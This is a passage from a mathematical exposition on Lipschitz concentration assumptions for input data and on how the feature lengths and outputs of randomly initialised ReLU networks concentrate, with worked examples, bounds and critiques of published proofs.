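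The order also matters in the proofs, which apply the assumption to functions such as φ(f_k(x)), which depend on the random weights, or to the inner product with the features of a second data point. If c were chosen after the function, it would be random too, and the proof would need a separate argument to keep it bounded away from zero. The safest wording is "there is a c > 0 such that, for every d and every Lipschitz φ on ℝ^d, the tail bound holds." Bombari and colleagues rely on the word "absolute" to exclude dependence on d.

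### Distributions that qualify

A Gaussian with covariance Σ has c = 1/(2‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the operator norm, so it qualifies if ‖Σ‖ stays bounded as d grows. The uniform distributions on the sphere of radius √d and on the continuous cube also qualify.

Strongly log-concave densities form a larger family, in which the coordinates need not be independent. A density exp(−U(x)) is strongly log-concave if the second derivative of U is at least 1/C in every direction, for some fixed C > 0. *Convergence and Concentration of Empirical Measures under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) records that such a density satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with constant C, on a scale where the standard Gaussian has constant 1. Herbst's argument then gives c = 1/(2C).

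Lipschitz maps produce new examples from known ones. If x has Lipschitz concentration with constant c and G is K-Lipschitz, then G(x) has Lipschitz concentration with constant c/K², by the same composition argument as for the feature map. G may not preserve the scaling conditions, so they must be checked again for G(x).

### Log-concavity alone is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues also list distributions with log-concave densities, without requiring the densities to be strongly log-concave. This is a mistake, and Bombari and colleagues leave these distributions off their list.

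Suppose the d coordinates are independent, each with density exp(−s) for s > 0. Then U(x) = x_1 + … + x_d is convex but has no curvature. The scaling conditions hold, since the mean squared length is 2d and the centred squared length is d. But the first coordinate is a 1-Lipschitz function with mean 1, and it exceeds its mean by more than t with probability exp(−1 − t). At t = 10 this is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the Gaussian bound 2exp(−t²/2) is about 4 × 10⁻²². With a smaller c the bound still fails, but at larger t. The assumption already fails for d = 1, so high dimension is not the cause.

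Log-concave data satisfy a weaker property, the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of φ(x) by a constant times E‖∇φ(x)‖². According to *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025), this inequality implies exponential tails, with t in the exponent where the sub-Gaussian bound has t². Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that one Poincaré constant works for all log-concave distributions with identity covariance, in every dimension. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (Li and Zadik, 2026) reports that three separate works proved this in October 2026. With exponential tails, the probability that the length of an input deviates by ε√d is at most exp(−cε√d) instead of exp(−cε²d), up to constants. This is still small enough for a union bound over any number of data points polynomial in d, so a proof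 that only needs the lengths could be adapted to log-concave data.

For log-concave data, recent work also relates the full assumption to one-dimensional projections. Bizeul conjectured that if every such projection is sub-Gaussian with the same parameter K, then the log-Sobolev constant is at most of order K². Li and Zadik prove a bound of order K²d^(1/4) and note that OpenAI, in parallel work, announced a proof of the optimal bound of order K². Projections are Lipschitz functions, so given the optimal bound, a family of log-concave distributions satisfies the assumption exactly when its projections have sub-Gaussian tails with a parameter that doesn't grow with d. Checking the projections is not enough for other distributions. The binary cube, for example, has projections with such tails but does not satisfy the assumption.

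### Data from a generator

Both papers also list data from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector z of r independent standard Gaussians, the latent variables, into an artificial image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish such images from real ones. After training, the generator is a fixed function G. If G is K-Lipschitz, the images G(z) have Lipschitz concentration with c = 1/(2K²).

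Nguyen and colleagues cite Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data …*, for this argument. Besides weight matrices and ReLU, that paper covers max-pooling, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and residual blocks, whose constant is at most 1 plus the product of the constants inside them. Every generator built from these layers is therefore Lipschitz, but the assumption also needs K to stay bounded as d grows. Seddik and colleagues state this condition clearly, but the one-line versions of the argument in the two later papers omit it.

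Their evidence that K stays bounded comes from spectral normalisation, a training technique that pulls the largest singular value of each weight matrix back towards a target σ*. They model training as a random walk in which each step adds Gaussian noise of size η to every weight and then applies the normalisation. For a network of N_G layers with widths d_i, they show that the Lipschitz constant settles, with high probability, at no more than about the product of √(σ*² + η²d_i d_{i−1}) over the layers. If every width is d, η = 1/d and σ* = 1, then each factor is √2. Ten layers give K ≤ 32 for any d, but c could be as small as 1/2048. Real gradients are not independent noise, so the result makes a bounded K plausible for a trained generator but does not prove it.

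The scaling conditions create another problem, which is in neither list. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total variance of G(z) is at most the expected sum of its squared partial derivatives. For a K-Lipschitz generator with r latent variables, that sum is at most rK². The scaling conditions require a total variance of at least ad, so K ≥ √(ad/r). For example, if a generator with 128 latent variables produces colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, scaled so that each pixel value has variance 1, then d = 49,152 and K is at least 19.6. The argument then cannot guarantee a value of c above 1/768. To keep K bounded as d grows, the number of latent variables has to grow at least in proportion to d.

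### From generated images to real ones

Seddik and colleagues use concentration to describe the features that image-recognition networks compute from generated images. They consider N feature vectors with n coordinates each, from a fixed number of classes, where N and n grow in proportion and each class has Lipschitz concentration. Let G_N be the N × N matrix of their inner products divided by n. They prove that the mean of (G_N + zI)⁻¹ is within order √(log n / n), in operator norm, of a fixed matrix that depends only on the class means and covariances. To this accuracy, G_N has the same eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors as the corresponding matrix for a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances.

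The experiment used 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers from the generator BigGAN, and three standard networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201) computed their features. The eigenvalue distribution and the two leading eigenvectors matched those of the Gaussian mixture, both for these images and for real photographs of the same three classes.

The eigenvalues can't establish that real images concentrate. Vectors of independent random signs have the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as Gaussian vectors, but they are uniform on the binary cube, where dimension-free Lipschitz concentration fails. *Concentration of measure and generalized product of random vectors* (2021) argues instead that the realism of GAN images "strongly suggests" that most commonly studied databases satisfy the concentration hypothesis.

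Realistic generated samples are also weak evidence that the data distribution concentrates, because a generator's output concentrates whether or not its training data did. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that if the latent variables are Gaussian and the network is K-Lipschitz, every projection of the centred output has a sub-Gaussian tail. More training data or a larger network cannot change this. Oriol (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already used extreme value theory to show that GANs cannot generate heavy-tailed distributions. The output dimension in the exponent of Tam and Dunson's theorem is unnecessary, because a projection of the output is a K-Lipschitz function of the latent variables and the Gaussian inequality applies to it directly.

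The theorem also covers diffusion models, which start from Gaussian noise and refine it in many small steps, but for these models K is the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the steps. If each of 1,000 steps had Lipschitz constant 1.01, K would be about 21,000. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an approximate version of the concentration property for these models.

Tam and Dunson tested generative models on heavy-tailed training data. They trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The generated samples matched the centre of the distribution well but contained no outliers. They also trained a GAN with 64 latent variables on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices. It reproduced the correlation between the indices but missed the extreme days.

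So a generator can produce convincing typical samples from a distribution that has no Lipschitz concentration. The theorem of Seddik and colleagues holds for generated data with a controlled K, but it doesn't carry over to the data the generator imitates. Financial returns fail the concentration assumption because of their heavy tails. Pixel values are bounded, so images can't fail that way, but they can fail because c shrinks as d grows.

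### Two classes

This failure occurs most often with labelled data. For example, let x equal m + z or −m + z with probability 1/2 each, where z is standard Gaussian and ‖m‖ = b√d for a constant b > 0. The class means are 2b√d apart. The scaling conditions hold, and the mean squared length of x is (1 + b²)d.

Let u be the unit vector along m. The projection u·x is a 1-Lipschitz function with mean 0, and it equals b√d or −b√d plus a standard Gaussian. At least half the time it lies b√d or more from its mean, so the assumption requires 1/2 ≤ 2exp(−cb²d), which means

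c ≤ (log 4)/(b²d).

For d = 10,000 and b = 1/2, the projection is within a few units of 50 or −50 and almost never near its mean. The constant c is at most 0.00055, about 900 times smaller than for a standard Gaussian.

Adding classes raises the limit on c only logarithmically. If one of M equally likely classes has its mean at distance b√d from the overall mean, the same argument gives c ≤ log(4M)/(b²d). With 1,000 classes, this is only about six times the limit for two classes.

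The assumption can therefore hold only within a class, unless the class means stay a bounded distance apart. If the classes are shifted copies of each other at distance Δ, the class averages of φ differ by at most Δ·Lip(φ), and the mixture has c of order 1/(1 + Δ²). The log-Sobolev inequality is unsuitable for checking the assumption. *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities for mollified compactly supported measures* (2014) takes a bounded distribution supported on separate pieces and adds Gaussian noise of variance δ. The log-Sobolev constant is then at least exp(C/δ) for small δ, but c does not go to zero with δ, because the pieces are a bounded distance apart.

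Proofs that ignore the classes fail because they assume that independent centred inputs are nearly perpendicular. In the example, two independent inputs from the same class have an inner product of about b²d, or 2,500, and squared lengths of about 12,500. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about 0.2, and it stays there as d grows. The remedy is to condition on the labels, subtract each class's own mean and treat the means separately, as Seddik and colleagues do.

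A single Gaussian generator can't produce several well-separated classes with a bounded K either. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux et al., 2022) proves that the Lipschitz constant must be large to fit separated modes. Suppose a generator splits its output equally between two regions at distance D and puts at most 1% of its samples in the gap. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the sets of latent vectors that map to the two regions are less than 0.026 apart, so K is at least about 40D. If D is of order √d, K is therefore at least of order √d. A conditional GAN avoids this because it in effect uses a different generator for each class, but its images concentrate only within each class.

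### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure concentration directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, to find out whether it explains adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. If every region containing 5% of the images has almost all other images close by, a classifier with a 5% error rate can't be robust. Their concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the ε-neighbourhood of a region with probability at least α can have. Lipschitz concentration makes h close to 1 once ε is large enough.

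For Euclidean distance, they searched over unions of balls. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with d = 784, they found a region containing 1.02% of the test images whose neighbourhood of radius 3.16 contained only 4.15%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with d = 3,072, they found a region containing 5.12% of the test images whose neighbourhood of radius 0.98 contained 6.56%.

We need to rescale these figures before comparing them with the assumption. CIFAR-10 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a centred image has length about 14 instead of √d ≈ 55. Multiplying the images by 4 corrects this and makes the radius 3.9. At that radius, any region with probability 5.12% under a standard Gaussian would grow to at least 98%, whereas the CIFAR-10 region grew to 6.56%.

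This result bounds c only weakly. Let φ be the distance to the region. Since φ is 0 with probability 0.051, the assumption gives Eφ ≤ √(3.67/c). Since φ exceeds 3.9 with probability 0.934, Eφ is at least about 3.7. So c ≤ 0.27, compared with 0.5 for a standard Gaussian. The radii suit the study of adversarial examples, but they are too small to show whether c is of order 1 or 1/d.

The average pixel value gives a simpler and more revealing test. It has Lipschitz constant 1/√d, so under the assumption it should vary between images by an amount of order 1/√d. But photographs differ in overall brightness by a similar amount at every resolution, so c falls like 1/d as the resolution grows. The same happens within a class. Whitening the data (applying a linear map that makes the covariance the identity) removes this failure, but it doesn't show that any nonlinear function concentrates.

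Most of the published measurements use the largest change in any pixel instead of Euclidean distance. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region containing 5.94% of the test images whose neighbourhood contained 18.13%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched over half-spaces and found one containing 5.22% whose neighbourhood contained only 6.28%. They also tested both methods on 30,000 Gaussian samples with d = 784, for which the true value is known to be 84.13% when the region has probability 1/2 and ε = 1. Half-spaces gave 84.18%, while the neighbourhood of every region found by the older method contained all the samples.

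In both papers, low values are good news because they mean that concentration doesn't rule out robust classifiers, but they also make it harder to justify assuming concentration. A finite search over regions can't certify that a data distribution concentrates, because it can only show that some region expands slowly. A better search may find one that expands even more slowly, as happened between 2019 and 2021.

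Searching over all regions doesn't solve this, because the search then overfits. Suppose we split the 30,000 Gaussian samples into two halves and define φ as the distance to the nearest point of the first half. φ is 0 on the first half and above 30 on the second, so the sample doesn't seem to concentrate at all. But on fresh draws φ is almost always above 30 and varies very little. Mahloujifar and colleagues met the same problem when they let the number of rectangles grow or used regions defined by a neural network. Their convergence theorem requires the sample size to grow much faster than the complexity of the regions.

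A finite sample can still refute the assumption reliably. A region that expands slowly, and does so again on separate test images, is evidence against a large c, as is a projection with a large variance. Once the data are scaled so that their centred length is √d, c can be at most 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance. With many more samples than dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is usually a good estimate of it.

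## Controlling the randomness of the weights, layer by layer

The data assumption controls how the features vary between inputs once the weights are fixed. It helps only if the features have the right length and f_k has a moderate Lipschitz constant in the input, so a proof must also show that both hold for nearly every draw of the weights. From here on, the input x is fixed and nonzero, and probabilities are over the weights unless stated otherwise.

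### Why one Gaussian inequality cannot cover every layer

The weights are independent Gaussians, but for k ≥ 2 we cannot apply the Gaussian inequality once to ‖f_k(x)‖ as a function of all the weights, because this function has an infinite Lipschitz constant. Since σ(st) = sσ(t) for s > 0, multiplying every weight by s multiplies f_k(x) by s^k. The distance between the old and new weights grows only like s, so the ratio of the change in ‖f_k(x)‖ to this distance grows like s^(k−1), which is unbounded for k ≥ 2.

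The length of f_k(x) has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, so no proof can give a sub-Gaussian bound for every t, whatever the constant c. The product of two standard Gaussians exceeds a large t most easily when both factors are near √t, which has probability about exp(−t), up to a polynomial factor. For k factors, the same reasoning gives exp(−(k/2)t^(2/k)). The length of f_k(x) has this kind of tail too.

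But the weights responsible for the heavy tail are rare, and there are two standard ways to deal with them. One is to go through the layers in order, using only the randomness of the current layer at each step. The other is to modify the function at the rare weights so that it is Lipschitz everywhere, then account for the change in its mean.

### One layer at a time

Hold W_1, …, W_{k−1} fixed and write v = f_{k−1}(x). As before, neuron j of layer k receives a Gaussian number w_j·v = β_k‖v‖g_j, where w_j is column j of W_k and the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. Squaring the activations and adding them up gives an exact formula:

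‖f_k(x)‖² = (n_k β_k²/2) · R_k · ‖f_{k−1}(x)‖², where R_k = (2/n_k) Σ_j σ(g_j)².

The random factor R_k has mean 1, and its distribution doesn't depend on v, so the factors R_1, …, R_k are independent.

R_k is an average over independent neurons, but its terms are squares of Gaussians, whose tails decay only exponentially. By Bernstein's inequality, the average of n independent variables with such tails differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−cn min(t, t²)), where c depends only on the scale of the variables. With t = 1/2, this shows that R_k lies between 1/2 and 3/2, except with probability exponentially small in n_k.

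For ReLU we can work out the constants. The moment generating function of σ(g)² is (1 + (1 − 2λ)^(−1/2))/2 for λ < 1/2, and the Chernoff bound then gives

P(R_k ≥ 3/2) ≤ exp(−0.0195 n_k) and P(R_k ≤ 1/2) ≤ exp(−0.0364 n_k).

The two bounds add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a layer of 1000 neurons, but to 0.17 for a layer of 100, which is too large to be useful over many layers.

Nguyen and colleagues use this argument in their Lemma C.1, which states that for each fixed k ≤ L − 1,

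‖f_k(x)‖² = Θ(d · n_1β_1² ⋯ n_kβ_k²)

with probability at least 1 − Σ_{l≤k} exp(−Ω(n_l)) − exp(−Ω(d)), jointly over the weights and x. Here Θ means "equal up to constant factors", and Ω means "at least a constant times". The proof is by induction on k. At k = 0 the claim is that ‖x‖² is of order d, which follows from the two data assumptions because the length is a 1-Lipschitz function of x. For the step from k − 1 to k, assume that the claim holds for f_{k−1}(x) and fix any x and W_1, …, W_{k−1} for which it does. Bernstein's inequality over W_k puts ‖f_k(x)‖² within a factor of 1/2 to 3/2 of its conditional mean, and the new failure probability adds to the old ones. In the printed proof the induction hypothesis has an extra factor N in its failure probabilities. The lemma concerns a single input, so this factor should not be there.

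The lemma also has a version for the average over inputs, E_x‖f_k(x)‖², in which the probability is over the weights alone and the term exp(−Ω(d)) disappears. The proof averages over x first. Neuron j then contributes E_x f_{k,j}(x)², which depends on the current layer only through w_j, so the contributions are again independent given the earlier layers. By the triangle inequality, the sub-exponential norm of each contribution, which measures the scale of its tail, is at most the average of the norms for the individual inputs. Bernstein's inequality then applies as before.

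The induction works because it conditions only on the layers below k, which leaves the entries of W_k independent. If we also conditioned on an event that involves W_k, such as a bound on its operator norm, the neurons would no longer be independent and Bernstein's inequality would not apply. *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis, 2020) must control a sum over neurons and also bound the operator norm. It first applies Bernstein's inequality to the unrestricted Gaussian matrix, then conditions on the bound. Since the bound holds with probability at least 1/2, conditioning at most doubles the failure probability.

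### What Θ hides

An error factor between 1/2 and 3/2 is harmless for one layer, but after k layers the induction only guarantees that the squared length is between 2^(−k) and 1.5^k times its expected value. For k = 10, this range is about 0.001 to 58. Nguyen and colleagues treat the depth as a constant, so they include these factors in the constants hidden by Θ, and they state that their constants may depend on L. The lemma is correct for any fixed depth, but it gives no information about a network whose depth grows with its width.

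A smaller tolerance per layer helps only partly. To keep the product of k factors within a constant of 1, each factor must stay within about 1/k of 1. Bernstein's inequality then gives a failure probability of about exp(−cn/k²) per layer, so the width must be much larger than k². This width requirement is too pessimistic because it allows for all k errors going in the same direction, when in fact the errors are independent and mostly cancel.

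To see how much they cancel, we need the variance of R_k. For a standard Gaussian g, σ(g)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. Averaging n copies and multiplying by 2 gives

Var(R_k) = (4/n) · (5/4) = 5/n.

One fifth of this comes from the number of neurons that happen to be on, and the rest from the sizes of their activations. A linear network, in which every neuron is always on, has 2/n instead.

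Under He initialisation with all widths equal to n, and d = n, the squared length ‖f_k(x)‖² is ‖x‖² R_1 ⋯ R_k. For R near 1, log R is about (R − 1) − (R − 1)²/2, which has mean −5/(2n) and variance 5/n to leading order. Summing the k independent logarithms gives log(‖f_k(x)‖²/‖x‖²) a mean of about −5k/(2n) and a variance of about 5k/n, so the spread in a network of depth L depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n. This approximation excludes the event that every neuron in a layer is off, which has probability 2^(−n) for each layer. The length is then exactly zero, so the exact logarithm has no finite mean or variance.

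The table compares a moderately deep, wide network with a very deep, narrow one. Squared lengths are relative to their expected value, and the ranges assume that their logarithms are Gaussian.

| | 10 layers of width 1000 | 50 layers of width 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log squared length | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| Median squared length | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Range containing 95% of draws | 0.63 to 1.5 | 0.013 to 6.4 |
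| Range guaranteed by factors of 1/2 to 3/2 | 0.001 to 58 | 10⁻¹⁵ to 6 × 10⁸ |

The length concentrates well enough for most purposes in the first network but not usefully in the second. He initialisation still keeps the second network's expected squared length at ‖x‖², but only about one draw in five reaches that value, and a few very large draws bring the average up to it.

The product formula also gives an exponential bound with the right dependence on depth. Since log R ≤ R − 1, we have R^q ≤ exp(q(R − 1)) for every q > 0. The moment generating function above shows that the mean of the right side is at most exp(4.1q²/n) for q ≤ n/8. Multiplying over k independent layers, applying Markov's inequality and choosing q = nt/(8.2k), we get

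P(‖f_k(x)‖² ≥ e^t ‖x‖²) ≤ exp(−nt²/(16.4k)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ k.

The lower tail has a similar bound, with an extra term of at most k·exp(−0.036n) for the event that some R_l falls below 1/2. The width now only has to be much larger than k, rather than k². For ten layers of width 1000, the squared length exceeds three times its expected value with probability at most 0.0007. The true probability is far smaller, but even this bound improves on the layer-by-layer argument, which allowed a factor as large as 58.

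### The log-normal limit

A sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian, so when depth and width grow together, the squared length should be close to log-normal. Hanin and Nica (2018) prove a more general result in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. They apply the Jacobian of a ReLU network (the matrix of derivatives of its features with respect to the input) to a fixed unit vector u. In a network without biases, f_k(x) is the Jacobian at x applied to x itself, so the feature length is the special case u = x/‖x‖.

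The Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which neurons are on. The diagonal matrices depend on the weights, which makes the product hard to analyse. Hanin and Nica handle this by flipping the signs of weights at random, which leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. They show that, when computing lengths, we can replace the zeros and ones with fair coin flips that are independent of the weights.

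For weights of variance 2/n_{l−1} but not necessarily Gaussian, the log squared length, after subtracting the logarithm of its expected value, is then approximately Gaussian with mean −s²/2 and variance

s² = 5(1/n_1 + … + 1/n_k) + 2(μ_4 − 3)‖u‖_4⁴/n_1.

Here μ_4 is the fourth moment of a weight rescaled to variance 1 (3 for a Gaussian), and ‖u‖_4⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates of u. The second term comes from the calculation for one layer. If the weights are symmetric but not Gaussian, the fourth moment of w·u is 3 + (μ_4 − 3)‖u‖_4⁴ instead of 3, and the variance of R becomes (5 + 2(μ_4 − 3)‖u‖_4⁴)/n. In the first layer, u can point along a single coordinate, and then ‖u‖_4⁴ = 1. In deeper layers, the features are spread over about n neurons, so ‖u‖_4⁴ is only about 6/n and the correction is of order 1/n², which is why the fourth moment matters only in the first layer.

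If the width goes to infinity first, with the depth fixed, the logarithm tends to 0. If the depth goes to infinity first, with the width fixed, the logarithm tends to −∞ because its mean per layer is negative (Hanin and Nica print ∞ instead of −∞). The log-normal limit describes the case in between, where k/n tends to a positive constant.

The theorem approximates the distribution of the log squared length, with an error of order (Σ1/n_l²)^(1/5) in any probability P(log squared length ≤ t). For ten layers of width 1000, this is 0.1 before multiplying by the constant. The paper's corollary for ReLU networks omits the power 1/5, giving an error term that does not follow from the theorem, and also inverts the ratio of widths that normalises the length. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a bound on the Lipschitz constant of f_k, but they cannot use this result for it because they need probabilities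 exponentially close to 1.

### Restricting the weights and extending the function

The second repair works for quantities that are not sums over independent neurons. It requires only a set of good weights on which the function is Lipschitz.

Let Z be the vector of all the weights, rescaled to variance 1, and let F be the function of interest. Suppose that Z lies outside a set G with probability p, and that F is K-Lipschitz on G. Define

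F̄(z) = inf over y in G of F(y) + K‖z − y‖.

The extension F̄ agrees with F on G. For z in G, choosing y = z gives F̄(z) ≤ F(z), and the Lipschitz property on G gives F(y) + K‖z − y‖ ≥ F(z) for every y in G, so F̄(z) ≥ F(z). The extension is also K-Lipschitz everywhere. For any z and z′, the triangle inequality gives F(y) + K‖z − y‖ ≤ F(y) + K‖z′ − y‖ + K‖z − z′‖, and taking the infimum over y gives F̄(z) ≤ F̄(z′) + K‖z − z′‖. *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part I* (2018) notes that such an extension exists for any subset of any metric space, so G does not have to be convex or even connected.

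The Gaussian inequality applies to F̄. Since F and F̄ can differ only outside G,

P(|F(Z) − EF̄(Z)| > t) ≤ p + 2exp(−t²/(2K²)).

*Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) uses a one-sided bound of this form.

The bound is centred at the mean of F̄, not of F, and proofs sometimes overlook the difference. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, gives an example in which it matters. Let F be 2^n at one vertex of the binary cube {0, 1}^n and 0 at all the others. Then F is constant on a set of probability 1 − 2^(−n), yet its mean is 1, so it concentrates at 0 and not at its mean. To move the centre to EF, we need some control of F outside G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

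|EF − EF̄| ≤ √p · (√(EF²) + √(EF̄²)),

so it is enough that p is exponentially small and that the two second moments grow at most polynomially. If |F| is at most B everywhere, Combes shows that the mean of F differs from its conditional mean on G by at most 2pB.

Combes points out that conditioning on G and then applying McDiarmid's inequality fails, because the variables are usually no longer independent. Conditioning does work for Gaussian weights if G is convex, because the conditional distribution is still strongly log-concave and so has Lipschitz concentration with a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. In the form that *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) quotes from Talagrand, the probability that F differs from its conditional mean by more than t is at most 4exp(−t²/(16K²)). This covers the most common choice of G, the set of weights for which every operator norm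 lies below a given bound, because that set is convex. For bounded weights, *Concentration Properties of Restricted Measures with Applications to Non-Lipschitz Functions* (2015) extends Talagrand's inequality to convex functions that are not Lipschitz.

### What the second repair costs

The feature length is a good test because we already know the answer. Take k layers of equal width n under He initialisation, with ‖x‖ = √n. The mean operator norm of each W_l is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so let G be the set where every operator norm is at most 4. By the Gaussian inequality, each layer's operator norm exceeds 4 with probability at most exp(−0.34n).

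Suppose we change one layer from W_l to W_l′ while staying in G. The features entering that layer have length at most 4^(l−1)‖x‖, and the later layers stretch the difference by at most 4^(k−l), so f_k(x) changes by at most 4^(k−1)‖x‖ times the operator norm of W_l − W_l′. Changing the layers one after another and adding up the changes introduces a factor √k, and rescaling the weights to variance 1 introduces √(2/n). In total,

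K = √(2k) · 4^(k−1).

For k = 2, K is 8 whatever the width, so the length is √n with fluctuations of order at most 8, which is a useful bound for very wide layers. For k = 10, K is about 1.2 million. The true standard deviation of the length is about √(5k)/2, or 3.5 for ten layers, so the layer-by-layer argument is far better here. The second repair gives a much weaker bound because it uses the operator norm, which measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in its worst direction. The features of a fixed input almost never point in that direction of the next matrix.

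The second repair is more useful within a single layer, for quantities that are not sums of independent terms. *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (2017) has a complete example. Take one neuron with standard Gaussian weights w, collect the N data points as the columns of a matrix X, and let s be the vector of the neuron's N activations. For a fixed matrix A of operator norm at most 1, sᵀAs/N is a weighted average of products of activations at different data points. Bernstein's inequality does not apply because the activations all depend on the same w and so are not independent. Since sᵀAs/N is quadratic in s, the Gaussian inequality does not apply either.

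For ReLU, the proof first notes that the length of s is a Lipschitz function of w with constant ‖X‖, and that its mean is at most t_0√N with t_0 = ‖X‖√(d/N). The length is therefore at most K√N with high probability for any K ≥ 4t_0. On the ball of that radius, sᵀAs is a Lipschitz function of s with constant 2K√N. (The paper has K√N, but the missing 2 only affects the constants.) The proof then extends the function beyond the ball, applies the Gaussian inequality to the extension, and bounds the shift in the mean by a constant times ‖X‖². Since K is still free, it finally sets K to the larger of 4t_0 and √t, so that the ball grows with the deviation t. The probability of a deviation t is then at most

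C exp(−(cN/‖X‖²) · min(t²/t_0², t)).

As in Bernstein's inequality, the tail is Gaussian for small deviations and exponential for large ones, although the N activations are dependent.

### Averages over neurons concentrate, but the output does not

Each entry of the conjugate kernel, like every quantity that has concentrated so far, is an average over many weights or neurons. Given the earlier layers, f_k(x)·f_k(y) is a sum over neurons of σ(w_j·a)σ(w_j·b), where a and b are the features of x and y one layer below. The terms are independent with exponential tails. For one layer and activations of order 1, Bernstein's inequality therefore shows that a width of order 1/ε² is enough to determine f_k(x)·f_k(y)/n_k to accuracy ε. The neural tangent kernel also tends to a fixed matrix as the widths grow. Nguyen and colleagues cite a bound for its entries that gives an error of (L + 1)ε when the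 width is of order 1/ε⁴ times a polynomial in L.

The network's output at a given input behaves differently. It is the sum of w_j f_{L−1,j}(x) over the neurons of the last hidden layer, where the w_j are independent Gaussians of variance β_L². Given the earlier layers, the output is therefore exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

V = β_L² ‖f_{L−1}(x)‖².

Under He initialisation, V is twice the average squared activation in the last hidden layer. *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* calls such an average a collective observable. This average concentrates as the width grows, and for ‖x‖² = d it tends to 1, so V tends to 2. The output tends to a Gaussian of variance 2, so even in an infinitely wide network, redrawing the weights changes the output at x with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The output is a sum of many terms, each with mean zero and size of order 1/√n,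 so the sum is of order 1 and has a random sign.

The fluctuations of V determine how far the output of a finite network is from Gaussian. Its kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, is exactly

3(1 + 5/n_1) ⋯ (1 + 5/n_{L−1}),

compared with 3 for a Gaussian. With ten hidden layers of width 1000 this is 3.15, and with fifty of width 100 it is 34. The depth-to-width ratio therefore decides both whether the feature length concentrates and whether the output is nearly Gaussian.

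### How fast the output becomes Gaussian

The mean of V equals the limiting variance, so the first-order effects of too much and too little variance cancel. The remaining distance between the output and its Gaussian limit is of order Var(V)/(EV)², or about 5L/n. *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* does not use this cancellation. It bounds the distance through the average size of the relative fluctuations of V, which is of order √(L/n), and obtains a rate of order 1/√n for fixed depth.

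Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a bound of order L/n for ReLU networks with a single input and Gaussian weights of suitable variances. The main theorem allows any independent, identically distributed weights with enough finite moments and any Lipschitz activation function. It gives a rate of 1/√n in both total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) and 1-Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance we have to move one distribution to obtain the other). A slower rate is natural because, with non-Gaussian weights, the output is no longer exactly Gaussian even when we fix the earlier layers. For several inputs, Celli proves the same rate for the probabilities of convex sets, under extra conditions on the activation function and the limiting covariance.

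These bounds also allow the depth to grow with the width, but only up to order (log₂ n)^(1/3). This is about 2.2 for n = 1000 and 2.7 for n = 1,000,000, so the result has little bearing on deep networks in practice. Celli notes that this depth limit is not sharp in several cases, including ReLU with Gaussian weights, where L/n tending to zero is enough. The main theorem assumes Gaussian biases of positive variance, so it does not directly cover the bias-free network of Nguyen and colleagues.

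Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the non-Gaussian weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and bound the error of each replacement. The standard bound contains the cube of the next layer's width, which would outweigh the gain from averaging. They avoid this by using the later layers, which are already Gaussian and average over the neurons, so the output depends only weakly on each one. With Gaussian biases, this gives a rate of Σ1/√n_k in total variation and 1-Wasserstein distance, and the weights need only finite third moments. The first layer must still have Gaussian weights, because the input dimension stays fixed and so there is no averaging over many inputs.

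Their main result is in 2-Wasserstein distance, which penalises large displacements more heavily. The introduction gives the rate as roughly n^(−1/4), but for networks with more than one hidden layer, all of equal width, the theorem as stated gives n^(−1/8), which is still 0.42 at n = 1000. The theorem requires the activation function to have three bounded derivatives if there are biases and 3 · 2^(L−1) if there are none, where L is the number of hidden layers. Neither version covers ReLU. The layer-by-layer argument still controls the feature length in a bias-free ReLU network with non-Gaussian weights if the weights are symmetric and have sub-Gaussian tails. Symmetry keeps the mean of R_k at 1, and Bernstein's inequality applies as before.

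## Proving that the features concentrate around their mean over the data

Once we fix the weights, the distance from the features to their data mean depends only on the input. Write this distance as

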